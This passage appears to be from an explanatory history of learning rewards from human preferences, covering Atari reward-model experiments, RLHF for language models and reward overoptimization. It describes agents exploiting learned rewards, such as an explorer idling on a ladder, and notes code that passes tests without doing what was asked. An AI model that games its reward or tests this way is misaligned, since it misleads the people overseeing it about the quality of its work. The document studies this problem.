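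The new agent did not do significantly better than agents with online feedback in any game, and it did much worse in *Hero*, *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*. Its task should have been easier than the original one, because it had the finished reward from its first step, while the first agent had learned from a reward that was almost meaningless at the start and changed after each of 500 rounds.

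For these three games, Ibarz and colleagues plot one training run each. The predicted reward rises over time, but the game score plummets when the agent learns to exploit a loophole, so the frozen reward was useful for training until then. Anyone who saw only the predicted reward would have concluded that the agent was still improving.

A reward model that had trained one agent well failed with the next, perhaps partly because the new agent trained on it for much longer. In the original run, new labels changed the reward model every 100,000 steps. The new agent spent 50 million steps on a single version, 500 times as long, with no new labels to correct any error it found. The new agent also made different random choices from the start, so it may have reached situations that the first agent never visited.

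The experiment can't separate these explanations because it introduced a new agent and stopped the labels at the same time. Ibarz and colleagues could have shown how much of the damage came from the missing labels alone by also continuing to train the original agent on the frozen reward model.

The reward model's fit to the labels did not reveal the problem either. In *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*, the loss stayed close to its minimum, closer than in *Q\*bert* or *Seaquest*. Most pairs of clips in the first two games are ties, and a reward model can fit a tie perfectly by predicting the same total reward for both clips. The loss therefore depends mostly on stretches where nothing happens, and an error near a key or a suspect barely raises it.

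### The ladder and the window

Ibarz and colleagues published videos of the loopholes but did not describe them in their paper. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* describes two of them. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the explorer has to climb a ladder to reach a key. The agent climbs to the top rung and stays there indefinitely. In *Private Eye*, the detective moves left and right below a window where a suspect is hiding, which increases the predicted reward but earns no points. Sometimes the detective jumps towards the suspect and misses. Neither paper describes the loophole in *Hero*.

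*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* explains the ladder as a confusion of reward with value, where value means how much reward an agent can expect from a situation onwards. The top rung has a high value because the key is close, but standing there earns nothing. The paper writes the confusion, leaving aside scale and zero point, as

learned reward = (1 − β) × true reward + β × value

where β is above 0 and at most 1. It then proves that in a simple example even a small β can lead to the worst possible behaviour.

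In that example, an agent waits in an ordinary state until it gets the chance to move to an intermediate state, from which it can reach the goal. Suppose the wait takes 100 steps on average, the intermediate state gives a reward of −1 per step and the goal gives 20. An agent that keeps going for the goal earns 19 every 102 steps, or about 0.19 per step. If the learned reward gives the intermediate state +1 instead of −1, staying there earns 1 per step, while going for the goal earns 21 every 102 steps, or about 0.21 per step. An agent maximizing the learned reward therefore stays in the intermediate state, where its true reward is −1 per step.

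This result occurs because the agent can't collect the large reward often but can remain indefinitely in a valuable intermediate situation, such as the top of a ladder. The paper also claims that the game ends once the agent has completed the level with the key, which is hard to reconcile with the 33,220 points that the human expert averaged in 2018. But the argument depends only on the key being harder to reach again than the top rung.

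Even a very small error in the predicted reward can keep the agent on the rung. The 2018 agents used a discount factor of 0.99, so a constant reward of x per step, collected forever, is worth 100x. If we ignore anything the agent could earn after taking the key, standing on the rung is worth more than taking the key when the rung's predicted reward per step is more than a hundredth of the key's.

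### Reward that arrives too early

It is less clear how the reward model learned to reward the top rung. The labels almost certainly came from the oracle, because Ibarz and colleagues froze the reward model from the best of several runs, and only the oracle set-ups had several runs. The oracle counts only the points scored within a clip, so the explanation in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* probably doesn't apply here. That paper attributes such errors to people, who prefer a clip that ends close to the key because they expect the explorer to take it next.

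Ibarz and colleagues give another explanation, which fits the oracle better. The predicted reward matched the true reward less closely over 25 steps than over 1,000. They write that this makes the reward model exploitable in games where an agent can take advantage of badly timed rewards.

Suppose the reward model gives the key's reward five steps too early, when the explorer reaches the top rung. In ordinary play the explorer goes on to take the key, so the total over a long stretch is still correct. The mistake wouldn't show up in most labels either. A 25-step clip that contains reaching the rung, taking the key, or both can start at 30 different points. For 20 of these, the clip contains both moments, so its total is correct. Only clips starting at the other 10 could reveal the mistake, and few clips in this game contain a key at all.

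An agent that stops at the top rung breaks the usual sequence and gets the reward without the key. It then gets the reward again at every step it stays there, because the reward model takes only the last four frames as input, and these look the same however long the explorer has been standing still.

The detective below the window could be a similar case, since he normally stands there just before catching the suspect. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* treats the failed jumps as a separate problem, in which the agent seems to get some learned reward for almost catching the suspect. Badly timed reward would also explain the failed jumps, because a jump that misses looks much like the start of one that succeeds.

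With online feedback, the oracle would have rated a clip of the explorer standing on the rung as tied with any other clip that scored no points. If some of those other clips show ordinary walking, such labels lower the predicted reward for standing on the rung to that of walking.

### How far online feedback prevents reward hacking

Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only when they stopped the human feedback. They suggest that keeping a person in the training loop is effective at preventing reward hacking in Atari games. Christiano and colleagues had similarly claimed in 2017 that online feedback stops the agent from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward.

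Agents found loopholes in the learned reward even with online feedback, but later labels closed them. Ibarz and colleagues saw runs in which the score fell for a while as the predicted reward rose, especially when the labels contained mistakes.

How quickly this happens depends on the labelling rate, which falls during training. By the end of a full schedule, the oracle was labelling about five pairs of clips per round of 100,000 steps. If a loophole took up a tenth of the agent's play, about one of those ten clips would show it. Human contractors labelled clips only about every twelve rounds, so the agent could practise the exploit for much longer before anyone could rate it as worse. If training ends during one of these drops, the finished agent keeps the bad behaviour.

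When humans supplied the labels, some bad behaviour persisted despite online feedback. Contractors labelled clips throughout training for the agents that let the ball drop in *Pong* and *Breakout* to get an easy hit, and for the explorer that learned to do very little. Ibarz and colleagues treat these cases as a mismatch between the score and what the contractors were teaching, and don't count them as reward hacking. The distinction helps with diagnosis because the loophole on the ladder came from an error in the reward model, while the dropped balls came from the labels. It makes little difference to someone who wanted a good *Pong* player. Online feedback removes errors that annotators can recognise in a short clip and are inclined to mark down.

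The researchers could also see the game score falling, which a real user could not. Without the score, the predicted reward would have looked excellent, and the labels might not have revealed the problem. A label records only which of two clips is better, so an annotator can keep answering normally while the agent gets steadily worse. An easy check, which neither team reports doing, would be to include pairs that compare the agent's current play with its play from a million steps earlier. If annotators keep preferring the older clip, something has gone wrong.

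The frozen test covers nine games. Without new labels, agents had the most trouble in *Hero*, *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*, which Ibarz and colleagues had added because they are hard to explore. Points are also rare in *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*, which leaves the reward model with few informative comparisons, but Ibarz and colleagues don't give *Hero* as an example of this. The early-only test in *Pong* shows that a reward model can also go wrong in a game with frequent points if all the labels come from terrible play. Ibarz and colleagues report no frozen test for reward models trained on contractors' labels, which would be the closest match to practical use.

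### Retraining as a test of a learned reward

The 2018 paper gives the frozen-model experiment about half a page, while McKinney and colleagues made the same procedure the subject of their 2023 study. They argue that if a learned reward can't train a new agent, the method has really learned a policy rather than a reward, and the reward model was an aid in training it. That is enough for someone who needs only that one agent in the environment where it trained, but not for someone who wants to reuse the reward later with a stronger learning algorithm or a different network.

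On the half-cheetah, new agents did worse on the frozen reward when the original agent had trained longer between rounds of labelling. Every reward model was trained on 2,000 comparisons, collected in 50 rounds of 40 on average. Only the original agent's training time changed. With 1 million steps in total, it trained for 20,000 steps between rounds, and with 8 million, for 160,000. It is therefore fairly clear that the choice of clips caused the difference. Each setting was tested with 50 new agents, so a few lucky or unlucky runs don't explain the trend.

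This failure looks different from the one in Atari, where the agents in *Hero*, *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye* learned for a while and then collapsed as they found a loophole. On the half-cheetah, the suspected cause was that a reward model trained mostly on good running gave beginner agents poor guidance. If so, the remedy is to keep enough labels on bad and mediocre behaviour. Adding labels on the latest behaviour helps against loopholes but could make this problem worse.

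The Atari designs suggest the same trade-off. The 2017 reward model discarded old labels, which kept it up to date but removed the early clips that a new agent would need. The 2018 model kept all its labels. No experiment has tested whether a new agent could learn from a frozen 2017-style Atari reward model.

### An average of five reward models

McKinney and colleagues' other main experiment used a grid of 20 by 20 squares, divided by a wall with a gap two squares wide. The true reward ranged from −1 to 10 and favoured staying in the inner half. The grid was small enough that they could calculate a nearly optimal policy for each frozen reward directly, instead of training new agents by trial and error. Any bad result therefore had to come from the reward rather than from poor learning.

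With a single reward model, some of these policies pursued false peaks in the predicted reward, which McKinney and colleagues call "reward delusions", and earned almost nothing. With an average of five reward models, none of the 20 repetitions had these failures.

If the five models' errors are independent, averaging them reduces the standard deviation from 1 to 0.45, and the highest of 100 errors falls from about 2.5 to about 1.1. The agent then chooses an ordinary good behaviour with a reward of 2 over the false peak. Reward models trained on overlapping labels share some errors, so the gain is smaller in practice.

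Ibarz and colleagues had dropped the ensemble in 2018, so the reward models that failed in *Hero*, *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye* were all single models. Ibarz and colleagues had judged the ensemble by the agents that trained alongside the reward model, and McKinney and colleagues also saw no benefit on that measure. An ensemble might still have made the failed reward models more robust, but nobody seems to have checked. Averaging might not have removed the loophole on the ladder, though, because five models trained on the same 25-step clips could all give the key's reward too early.

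The results were less clear in a second grid world, which had 10 by 10 squares and a single reward in one corner. Longer training between labels did no visible harm to the new agents, which did slightly better than the originals. But after 400,000 steps the learned reward moved further from the true one, as measured by the distance that Gleave and colleagues proposed for comparing reward functions. A learned reward can evidently become less accurate overall without becoming worse for training agents, at least when its errors are in states that no good policy would visit.

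McKinney and colleagues are cautious about generalizing their findings, because their small experiments used simple true rewards and labels generated by a program. What helped there may not help in larger experiments, and they say it is unclear whether the same phenomenon caused the failures in Atari.

### Comparing the agent with a reference policy

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* takes a more direct approach to loopholes. It starts from a handcrafted reward that an agent is known to exploit and learns a correction to it from preferences:

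new reward = handcrafted reward + correction

In each round, the method trains an agent on the current reward, then pairs each of the agent's episodes with one from a reference policy, which can be a simple rule or a previously used controller. The reference policy provides a contrast, so it doesn't have to be good. Even a behaviour the agent constantly repeats is then compared with something else, which addresses the problem of ties between two clips of the same exploit.

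The two episodes in a pair often leave open what the correction should be. Say the handcrafted reward gives the agent's episode 10 and the reference episode 4, but the annotator prefers the reference. The method can raise the 4 or lower the 10. The loss function favours lowering the 10:

loss = preference loss + λ₁ × (corrections on pairs already ranked correctly)² + λ₂ × (correction on the preferred episode of a wrongly ranked pair)²

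The preference loss is the usual one, and the squared terms are averages over the pairs. The λ₁ term preserves the handcrafted reward where it already agrees with the annotator. The λ₂ term discourages changes to the reward for the episode the annotator liked, so most of the correction falls on the one they disliked. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ shrink over the rounds, so training on the labels can still correct any other kinds of error in the handcrafted reward.

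The design assumes that the harmful mistakes in a handcrafted reward are mostly overestimates. This is plausible because an agent seeks out behavior whose reward is overestimated, and according to the paper, overestimates account for most of the examples of reward hacking that Krakovna and colleagues collected. One of the paper's own examples is a traffic controller rewarded for the average speed of the cars, which can score well by blocking the on-ramps so that merging cars don't slow the motorway traffic.

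On a set of tasks designed to provoke reward hacking, the method needed substantially fewer preferences than learning a reward from scratch. The corrected rewards also passed the retraining test that the Atari reward models had failed in three games, except in glucose monitoring, where the agent did well at first and then got worse, as in *Montezuma's Revenge*. Whether a frozen reward passes may therefore depend on how long the new agent trains.

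The labels in these tests came from a program that chose according to the Bradley-Terry formula. The labels contained random mistakes, but they did not systematically favor hits over points, and they did not depend on a view that a robot hand could block.

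## How reward design changed after the Atari experiments

In November 2018, the same month as Ibarz and colleagues' paper, DeepMind published *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, a research agenda that proposes learned reward models as a general method for making agents do what their users intend. Three of its six authors, Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg, had also worked on the 2017 experiments.

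### What the 2018 agenda took from Atari

The agenda assumes that a program can learn a user's intentions accurately enough, and that for many tasks judging the outcome is easier than producing it. The second assumption clearly holds for a backflip, but it can fail for a yes-or-no question, where checking the answer may be as hard as finding it. Leike and his co-authors argue that if the user also asks for an explanation, judging the response is again easier than producing it.

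"Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling" proposes recursive reward modeling for results that are too long or too technical for a person to judge unaided. To train an agent that writes fantasy novels, for example, someone would have to read every novel it produced. Other agents, trained on easier tasks, could summarise the plot, check the grammar and assess the characters to help the person judge. It was unclear whether the helpers' mistakes would add up or cancel out.

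*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* uses the Atari experiments as evidence both for and against reward modeling. It reprints the plots in which the predicted reward rises while the game score collapses. It also cites the experiments among "a few examples" indicating that agents can be kept from exploiting a learned reward in practice. It calls the uncertainty about whether this will hold more widely "possibly the greatest weakness of reward modeling".

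It also reprints the plots of predicted against true reward over 1,000 steps, as an example of how to check a reward model before trusting it. It lists *Hero* among the games with a well-aligned reward model, but *Hero* was also one of the three games in which new agents did much worse when trained on a frozen reward model. A good fit on one agent's play is evidently weak evidence that the reward model will work for the next agent.

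The agenda recommends that further research use the method that made the Atari results measurable. Researchers can take any benchmark with a programmed reward, hide that reward from the agent, and use it to generate labels and grade the result.

Researchers who used Atari to compare learning algorithms had no reason to hide the score, and they mostly kept training on it. The later methods for handling unclipped rewards also relied on it, and *Beyond The Rainbow* (2024) trained its agents on the score. The influence of the 2017 and 2018 experiments is easier to find in work on text.

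### Comparisons of text

A language model is a network that can write text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied the Atari method to OpenAI's language model GPT-2. They wrote that reward learning with modern neural networks had been applied only to "relatively simple simulated environments", while people usually express complicated goals in language.

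In their version the policy is the language model, each token is an action, and an episode is one continuation of a story or one summary. Annotators saw an opening passage with four possible continuations and picked the best. Offering four choices spread the cost of reading the passage over more text. If r₁ to r₄ are the predicted rewards, the probability of choosing answer b is

P(b) = exp(r_b) / [exp(r₁) + exp(r₂) + exp(r₃) + exp(r₄)]

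With two answers instead of four, this formula is the same as the Bradley-Terry formula from the Atari experiments. Ziegler and colleagues first asked annotators for ratings from 1 to 10, but the ratings drifted during training as annotators got used to the changing model.

The main addition was a penalty for drifting away from the original language model, an idea they took from earlier work by Natasha Jaques and colleagues. For an opening x and an answer y, the policy trains on

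R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)]

where π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives this answer, ρ(y|x) is the probability that the original model gives it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Averaged over the policy's answers, the logarithm is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Suppose a summary has 75 tokens and the policy has made each of them 10 percent more likely. The logarithm is then 75 × log 1.1 = 7.1, and at β = 0.1, a value they used for news articles, the penalty is 0.71. The reward model's output was scaled to a standard deviation of 1, so this is a substantial deduction.

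The penalty keeps the policy close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on. Without it, a policy rewarded for positive sentiment produced strings of cheerful but disconnected words. An Atari agent that starts with random weights has no sensible behaviour to stay close to. The closest equivalent for Atari was the imitation loss in the 2018 experiments.

Annotators preferred continuations from the model trained on 5,000 comparisons to the original model's 88 percent of the time when asked to choose positive text, and 86 percent when asked to choose vivid description.

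One run failed in a way that recalls a weakness of comparisons in Atari. A programming error reversed the sign of the reward, which would usually have produced gibberish. But the error also reversed the sign of the penalty, so the text stayed fluent while the policy learned to produce whatever annotators liked least. Annotators had been told to give sexually explicit text low ratings, and the model soon produced only that. The researchers were asleep and didn't discover the problem until training had finished. Annotators could only say which continuation was best, not that all four were terrible. Ziegler and colleagues suggest letting any annotator stop the run.

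### Summaries that copied

Training a model to summarize news articles and Reddit posts with the same method took 60,000 labels, and the result was more doubtful. The model mostly learned to copy, and 98 percent of the sentences in its news summaries came whole from the source. Annotators still preferred its summaries to human-written ones 96 percent of the time for Reddit and 84 percent for news.

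Copying helps accuracy, because a sentence lifted from an article is usually still true. The researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind. For the model trained on human preferences, 29 news summaries and 26 Reddit summaries were accurate, compared with 19 and 8 for a model trained by imitation. However, annotators slightly preferred summaries that were just the first three sentences of the text to those from the model trained on preferences. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some annotators checked for copied text as a quick way to tell that a summary was accurate, which is the same kind of failure as the robot hand in front of the camera.

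Ziegler and colleagues blamed poor label quality, which they said online feedback made worse. By the time they identified a careless annotator, the reward model might already have trained on that person's answers. Running labeling and training at the same time also made the software hard to debug. They planned to work in batches instead, collecting labels, training a reward model, freezing it while the policy trained, then collecting labels on the new policy's outputs and repeating.

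Freezing the reward model between batches means that the policy trains against a fixed reward model for part of each cycle, as it did in the set-up that had failed in three Atari games. The text experiments also gave some reason for caution. For summaries, annotators preferred the policy trained with labels collected throughout to the one trained with labels collected at the start about 65 percent of the time, though there was only one run of each. For continuations, the two methods worked equally well.

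### One reward for a whole answer

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, made the move to batches and supervised their annotators much more closely. They answered questions in a shared chat room and gave regular feedback on people's work. Annotators then agreed with the researchers 77 percent of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other. The team went back to pairs, with the loss

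loss = −log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

for a preferred summary y₁ and a rejected summary y₂. Here σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), so this is the Atari loss without its allowance for random answers. The difference is that r is now one number for a whole summary, which the policy receives when it has finished writing, where the Atari loss compared sums over 25 steps.

This change removes several problems found in the Atari work. Adding a constant to the reward model's output no longer matters, because every summary receives one reward and all totals shift by the same amount. A policy can't earn a reward repeatedly by going in circles or standing on a ladder. Annotators compare two complete summaries of the same post, so they don't have to guess what would have happened next. However, the policy receives only a single number at the end, so it can't tell which words were good. Labels on Atari clips didn't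 show which steps were good either, but the reward model at least divided the credit among them.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, extended the method from summaries to almost any written request. They hired 40 contractors to write example answers and rank answers from OpenAI's models. To produce InstructGPT, they trained GPT-3 first on the examples and then to score well on a reward model fitted to the rankings. The 2018 Atari experiments also used demonstrations first and then preferences.

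| | Atari, 2017 | GPT-2, 2019 | Summaries, 2020 | InstructGPT, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What people compared | Two clips | Four texts | Two summaries | Several answers, ranked |
| Amount of feedback | 5,500 labels | 5,000 for style, 60,000 for summaries | About 65,000 labels | Rankings for 33,000 prompts |
| When it was collected | Throughout training | Throughout or at the start | In large batches | Mostly before reinforcement learning |
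| Starting policy | Random weights | GPT-2 | Model trained on summaries by people | GPT-3 trained on example answers |
| Main measure of success | Hidden game score | Human preference | Human preference | Human preference |

Annotators preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, annotators preferred InstructGPT's answers 85 percent of the time. Ouyang and colleagues caution that the model follows the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and researchers, and not "human values" in general.

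Stiennon and colleagues also needed thousands of hours of labelling, compared with a few hours for an Atari game. Training their larger model with reinforcement learning took about 320 GPU-days.

### Text has no hidden score

The most important loss, shown in the last row of the table, is an independent score. Every Atari episode produced a score that neither the annotators nor the reward model could influence. To evaluate a summary, the researchers had to ask people whether it was good, and often these were the people who had supplied the training labels. Ziegler and colleagues call this perilous because this kind of evaluation shows that a policy satisfies its annotators, but not that their judgments capture what matters.

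Summarisation had a handcrafted measure, ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with one written by a person, but it was too unreliable to serve as a reward the way the Atari score had. Stiennon and colleagues found that ROUGE agreed with annotators about 57 percent of the time on summaries from models trained by imitation, but only about 50 percent of the time, no better than chance, on summaries from models trained with human feedback.

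"Learning to summarize from human feedback" trained policies against one fixed reward model, with penalties of different strengths for moving away from the starting model. Paid labelers then compared the policies' summaries with human-written ones. Policies that stayed fairly close to the starting model improved. Those that moved further got worse even though the reward model predicted they would be better, and eventually its predictions were the opposite of people's preferences. The Atari plots of frozen reward models have the same shape, but measuring the points on those curves didn't require paid human comparisons.

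ROUGE failed in the same way. When Stiennon and colleagues generated many summaries and kept the one with the highest ROUGE score, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than when they selected by the learned reward. So the learned reward was exploitable, but it was still a better target than ROUGE, a handcrafted metric.

Ziegler and colleagues had already brought back a hidden score on a small scale. They trained a classifier on Amazon reviews to distinguish positive from negative text, then had a program always choose the continuation the classifier rated most positive. A policy trained on 20,000 to 60,000 of these choices scored nearly as well as one trained directly on the classifier's score. The hidden score made the experiment measurable, but it was a poor stand-in for what people meant by positive and happy. In 77 percent of comparisons, people preferred text from a policy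 trained on 5,000 human labels to text from one trained on the classifier.

### A gold reward model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, did this on a much larger scale. They took a reward model with 6 billion parameters from the InstructGPT project, called it the "gold" model, and treated its scores as the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred, as the Atari oracle had done. They then trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on these labels and optimised policies against the proxies. Because grading an answer with the gold model cost almost nothing, they could track the true reward throughout optimisation as it rose and then fell.

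They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, with the drift penalty switched off in most runs. The other was best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy alone, generates n answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. They measured how far either method had moved from the starting policy by

d = √KL

where KL is the divergence from the starting policy. The gold reward, counted from zero at the start, followed a simple formula for each method. The last three rows below follow from setting the slope, or the reward itself, to zero:

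| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gold reward at distance d | d(α − βd) | d(α − β log d) |
| Distance at the peak | α / 2β | exp(α/β − 1) |
| Gold reward at the peak | α² / 4β | β exp(α/β − 1) |
| Distance at which all gains are lost | α / β | exp(α/β) |

The constants α and β differ between the two methods. Roughly, α is how fast the gold reward climbs at first, and β is how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it. For best-of-n with α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold reward peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, and at d = 5 the answers are no better than at the start. Halving β doubles both the peak reward and the distance at which it occurs.

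Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data with n up to 1,000, and its prediction held when they ran the experiment up to 60,000. This was a fairly demanding test, though less of a stretch than it sounds, because the distance d grows slowly with n, from about 2.4 to 3.2 over that range. The formula for reinforcement learning can't be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite, but the other forms they tried fitted worse.

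Larger proxies had a smaller β, so a policy could gain more before the decline. More labels also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were hardly better than chance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for the number of labels, the quantity that someone planning to hire annotators would most want to calculate.

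Gao and colleagues found that policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their peaks at almost the same distance, with nearly the same gap between proxy and gold reward. This was unexpected, because Krakovna and colleagues' warning about better algorithms would suggest that a more capable policy finds a proxy's errors sooner. But Gao and colleagues compared only these two sizes, and add that their models were not powerful enough to manipulate a proxy deliberately.

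### Why the gold reward falls

Random error in the proxy would not be enough to explain a decline. Suppose the proxy's score is the gold score plus independent noise, with both normally distributed around zero. The expected gold score of an answer is then

expected gold = proxy × Var(gold) / [Var(gold) + Var(noise)]

where Var is the variance. If the variances are equal, each extra point of proxy reward brings half a point of gold reward. Part of the effort goes into selecting lucky errors, but the gold reward never falls.

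Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. Among ordinary answers, longer ones may usually be better, and a proxy that learns this will keep rewarding length after it stops helping. They had seen policies exploit this in other experiments. Stiennon and colleagues' reward models had a similar bias. When people improved a summary by shortening it, the larger reward model rated the improved version higher 63 percent of the time, while human judges preferred it 76 percent of the time.

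The drift penalty made a policy settle closer to its starting point but did not raise the gold reward at any given distance, so its effect was like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

Fresh labels should help more. Gao and colleagues work out what happens if the distance d is divided into k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. Every round adds (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and the k rounds together give

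gold reward = d(α − β log d + β log k)

The gain from k rounds over a single round is βd log k. Ten rounds therefore add 2.3βd, and a hundred add only twice that. This result is derived rather than measured, and it assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add. It gives a reason for the Atari teams' finding that continued feedback protects against exploitation, and suggests that the first few updates matter most.

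A gold model is also a weaker standard than a game score. The score in *Breakout* counts bricks and doesn't depend on a learned model, but the gold model is a network fitted to human labels and can be wrong in the same cases as the proxies. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this overlap and a larger limitation, which is that their set-up can't detect when labels differ from what people want. They give OpenAI's robot hand as an example of such a difference.

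Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a way to train a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall with such methods, using GPT-4's judgments in place of a gold reward. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results well, though a simple quadratic in d fitted them about equally well.

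### Programmed rewards for mathematics and code

Researchers have returned to manually specified reward functions for an important group of problems whose answers a program can check, although Ibarz and colleagues opened their 2018 abstract by asserting that "we cannot rely on" such functions for complex real-world problems. A program can compare the answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or run a piece of code to see whether it works. The result is similar to an Atari score and takes little enough computation to produce for every attempt.

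The Chinese company DeepSeek used rewards of this kind for the reasoning models in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It trained the first model, R1-Zero, without example answers. The reward depended on whether the result was correct, which was checked by matching answers or running code, and whether the output followed the required format. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to cover later work, describes these rewards in detail.

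R1-Zero reasoned well, but its text was hard to read and mixed languages, especially English and Chinese. Neither of the two checks rewarded readable prose. As part of the fix, DeepSeek added a third check that rewarded keeping to one language, similar to the extra terms in the reward formulas for simulated robots.

For the full R1 model, DeepSeek alternated between examples and reinforcement learning:

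1. The model trained on a few thousand examples of readable, conversational reasoning.
2. Reinforcement learning followed, with rules alone supplying the reward: accuracy, format and consistent language.
3. The model generated many answers, and DeepSeek selected the best and mixed them with material on other subjects. It trained on about 800,000 of these examples.
4. In a second round of reinforcement learning, on all kinds of requests, reward models fitted to preferences joined the rules, to make the model more helpful and less harmful.

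According to the survey, rules come first because reasoning skills are fragile at first and rules are a safe way to build them. Learned rewards become usable only when those skills are firmly in place. This fits what Gao and colleagues found, since a long run against a fixed reward model gives a policy time to find the model's errors, while a check for the right answer doesn't become less accurate as the policy moves away from its starting point.

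A rule still covers only what its programmer thought to check. A model can reach the right number by faulty reasoning, and code can pass a set of tests without doing what the user asked, which is the same problem as in *CoastRunners*. R1 therefore makes sensible use of rules where a program can recognise success and learned preferences where it can't. This also narrows the 2018 claim, because complex problems don't always need a learned reward, though judging helpfulness still does because nobody has a formula for it.

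### How much the Atari experiments mattered

Language models trained on human preferences made the Atari papers famous under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). According to one common account, RLHF began with the 2017 paper. Ouyang and colleagues write that it was originally developed for simple simulated robots and Atari games, and they describe InstructGPT as a direct application of it to language. Christiano and Leike co-wrote both papers, so this account comes partly from the method's inventors.

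The transfer of preference learning from games to text is well documented. Christiano worked on the 2017 experiments and all three OpenAI language projects, and Amodei worked on both Atari papers and the first two language projects. Ziegler and colleagues also say that they followed the 2017 method in asking people to choose between answers.

In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues, including Christiano and Amodei from the 2017 Atari paper, traced their approach to reward modelling back to "learning to rank", a field that covers tasks such as ordering search results. They mention the game and robot experiments as related work. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), an overview of the field, calls the 2017 paper the primary reference and credits it with introducing RLHF, but places it within an older literature on learning from preferences, from which many current techniques descend.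 It identifies a further shift in the proposal to use reward models as a general method for studying alignment.

The choice model came from statistics, and earlier researchers had already fitted rewards to comparisons. The 2017 experiments showed that combining the two could train a deep network from pixels with a few hours of a person's time. The language projects took their drift penalty from Jaques and colleagues and added a policy that could already write, since a similar number of comparisons would not have taught it English.

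It is harder to say what would have happened without the Atari work. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defends his reasons for working on RLHF between 2017 and 2020 and answers critics who think the research did more harm than good. In the discussion of that piece, one participant argued that RLHF made little commercial difference, since imitation worked nearly as well. Another replied that RLHF was roughly the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and guessed that ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as an extra $10 billion of investment would have.

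InstructGPT provides a little evidence on the first point. Annotators preferred it 73 percent of the time over a baseline trained only on example answers. That is a clear advantage, but it doesn't show how much customers would have paid for it. The $10 billion figure is a guess about ChatGPT as a whole.

Another commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* doubts that the method depended on its inventors at all. The commenter believes that John Schulman's team built ChatGPT and that Schulman, who was interested in reinforcement learning, would have turned to language models after GPT-3 anyway. In at least one parallel effort, Florian Böhm and colleagues independently learned a reward from human ratings of summaries and trained a policy on it in 2019, while Ziegler and colleagues were training GPT-2. But this was two years after the Atari paper, so we can't tell from it what Böhm's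 group would have done without that paper.
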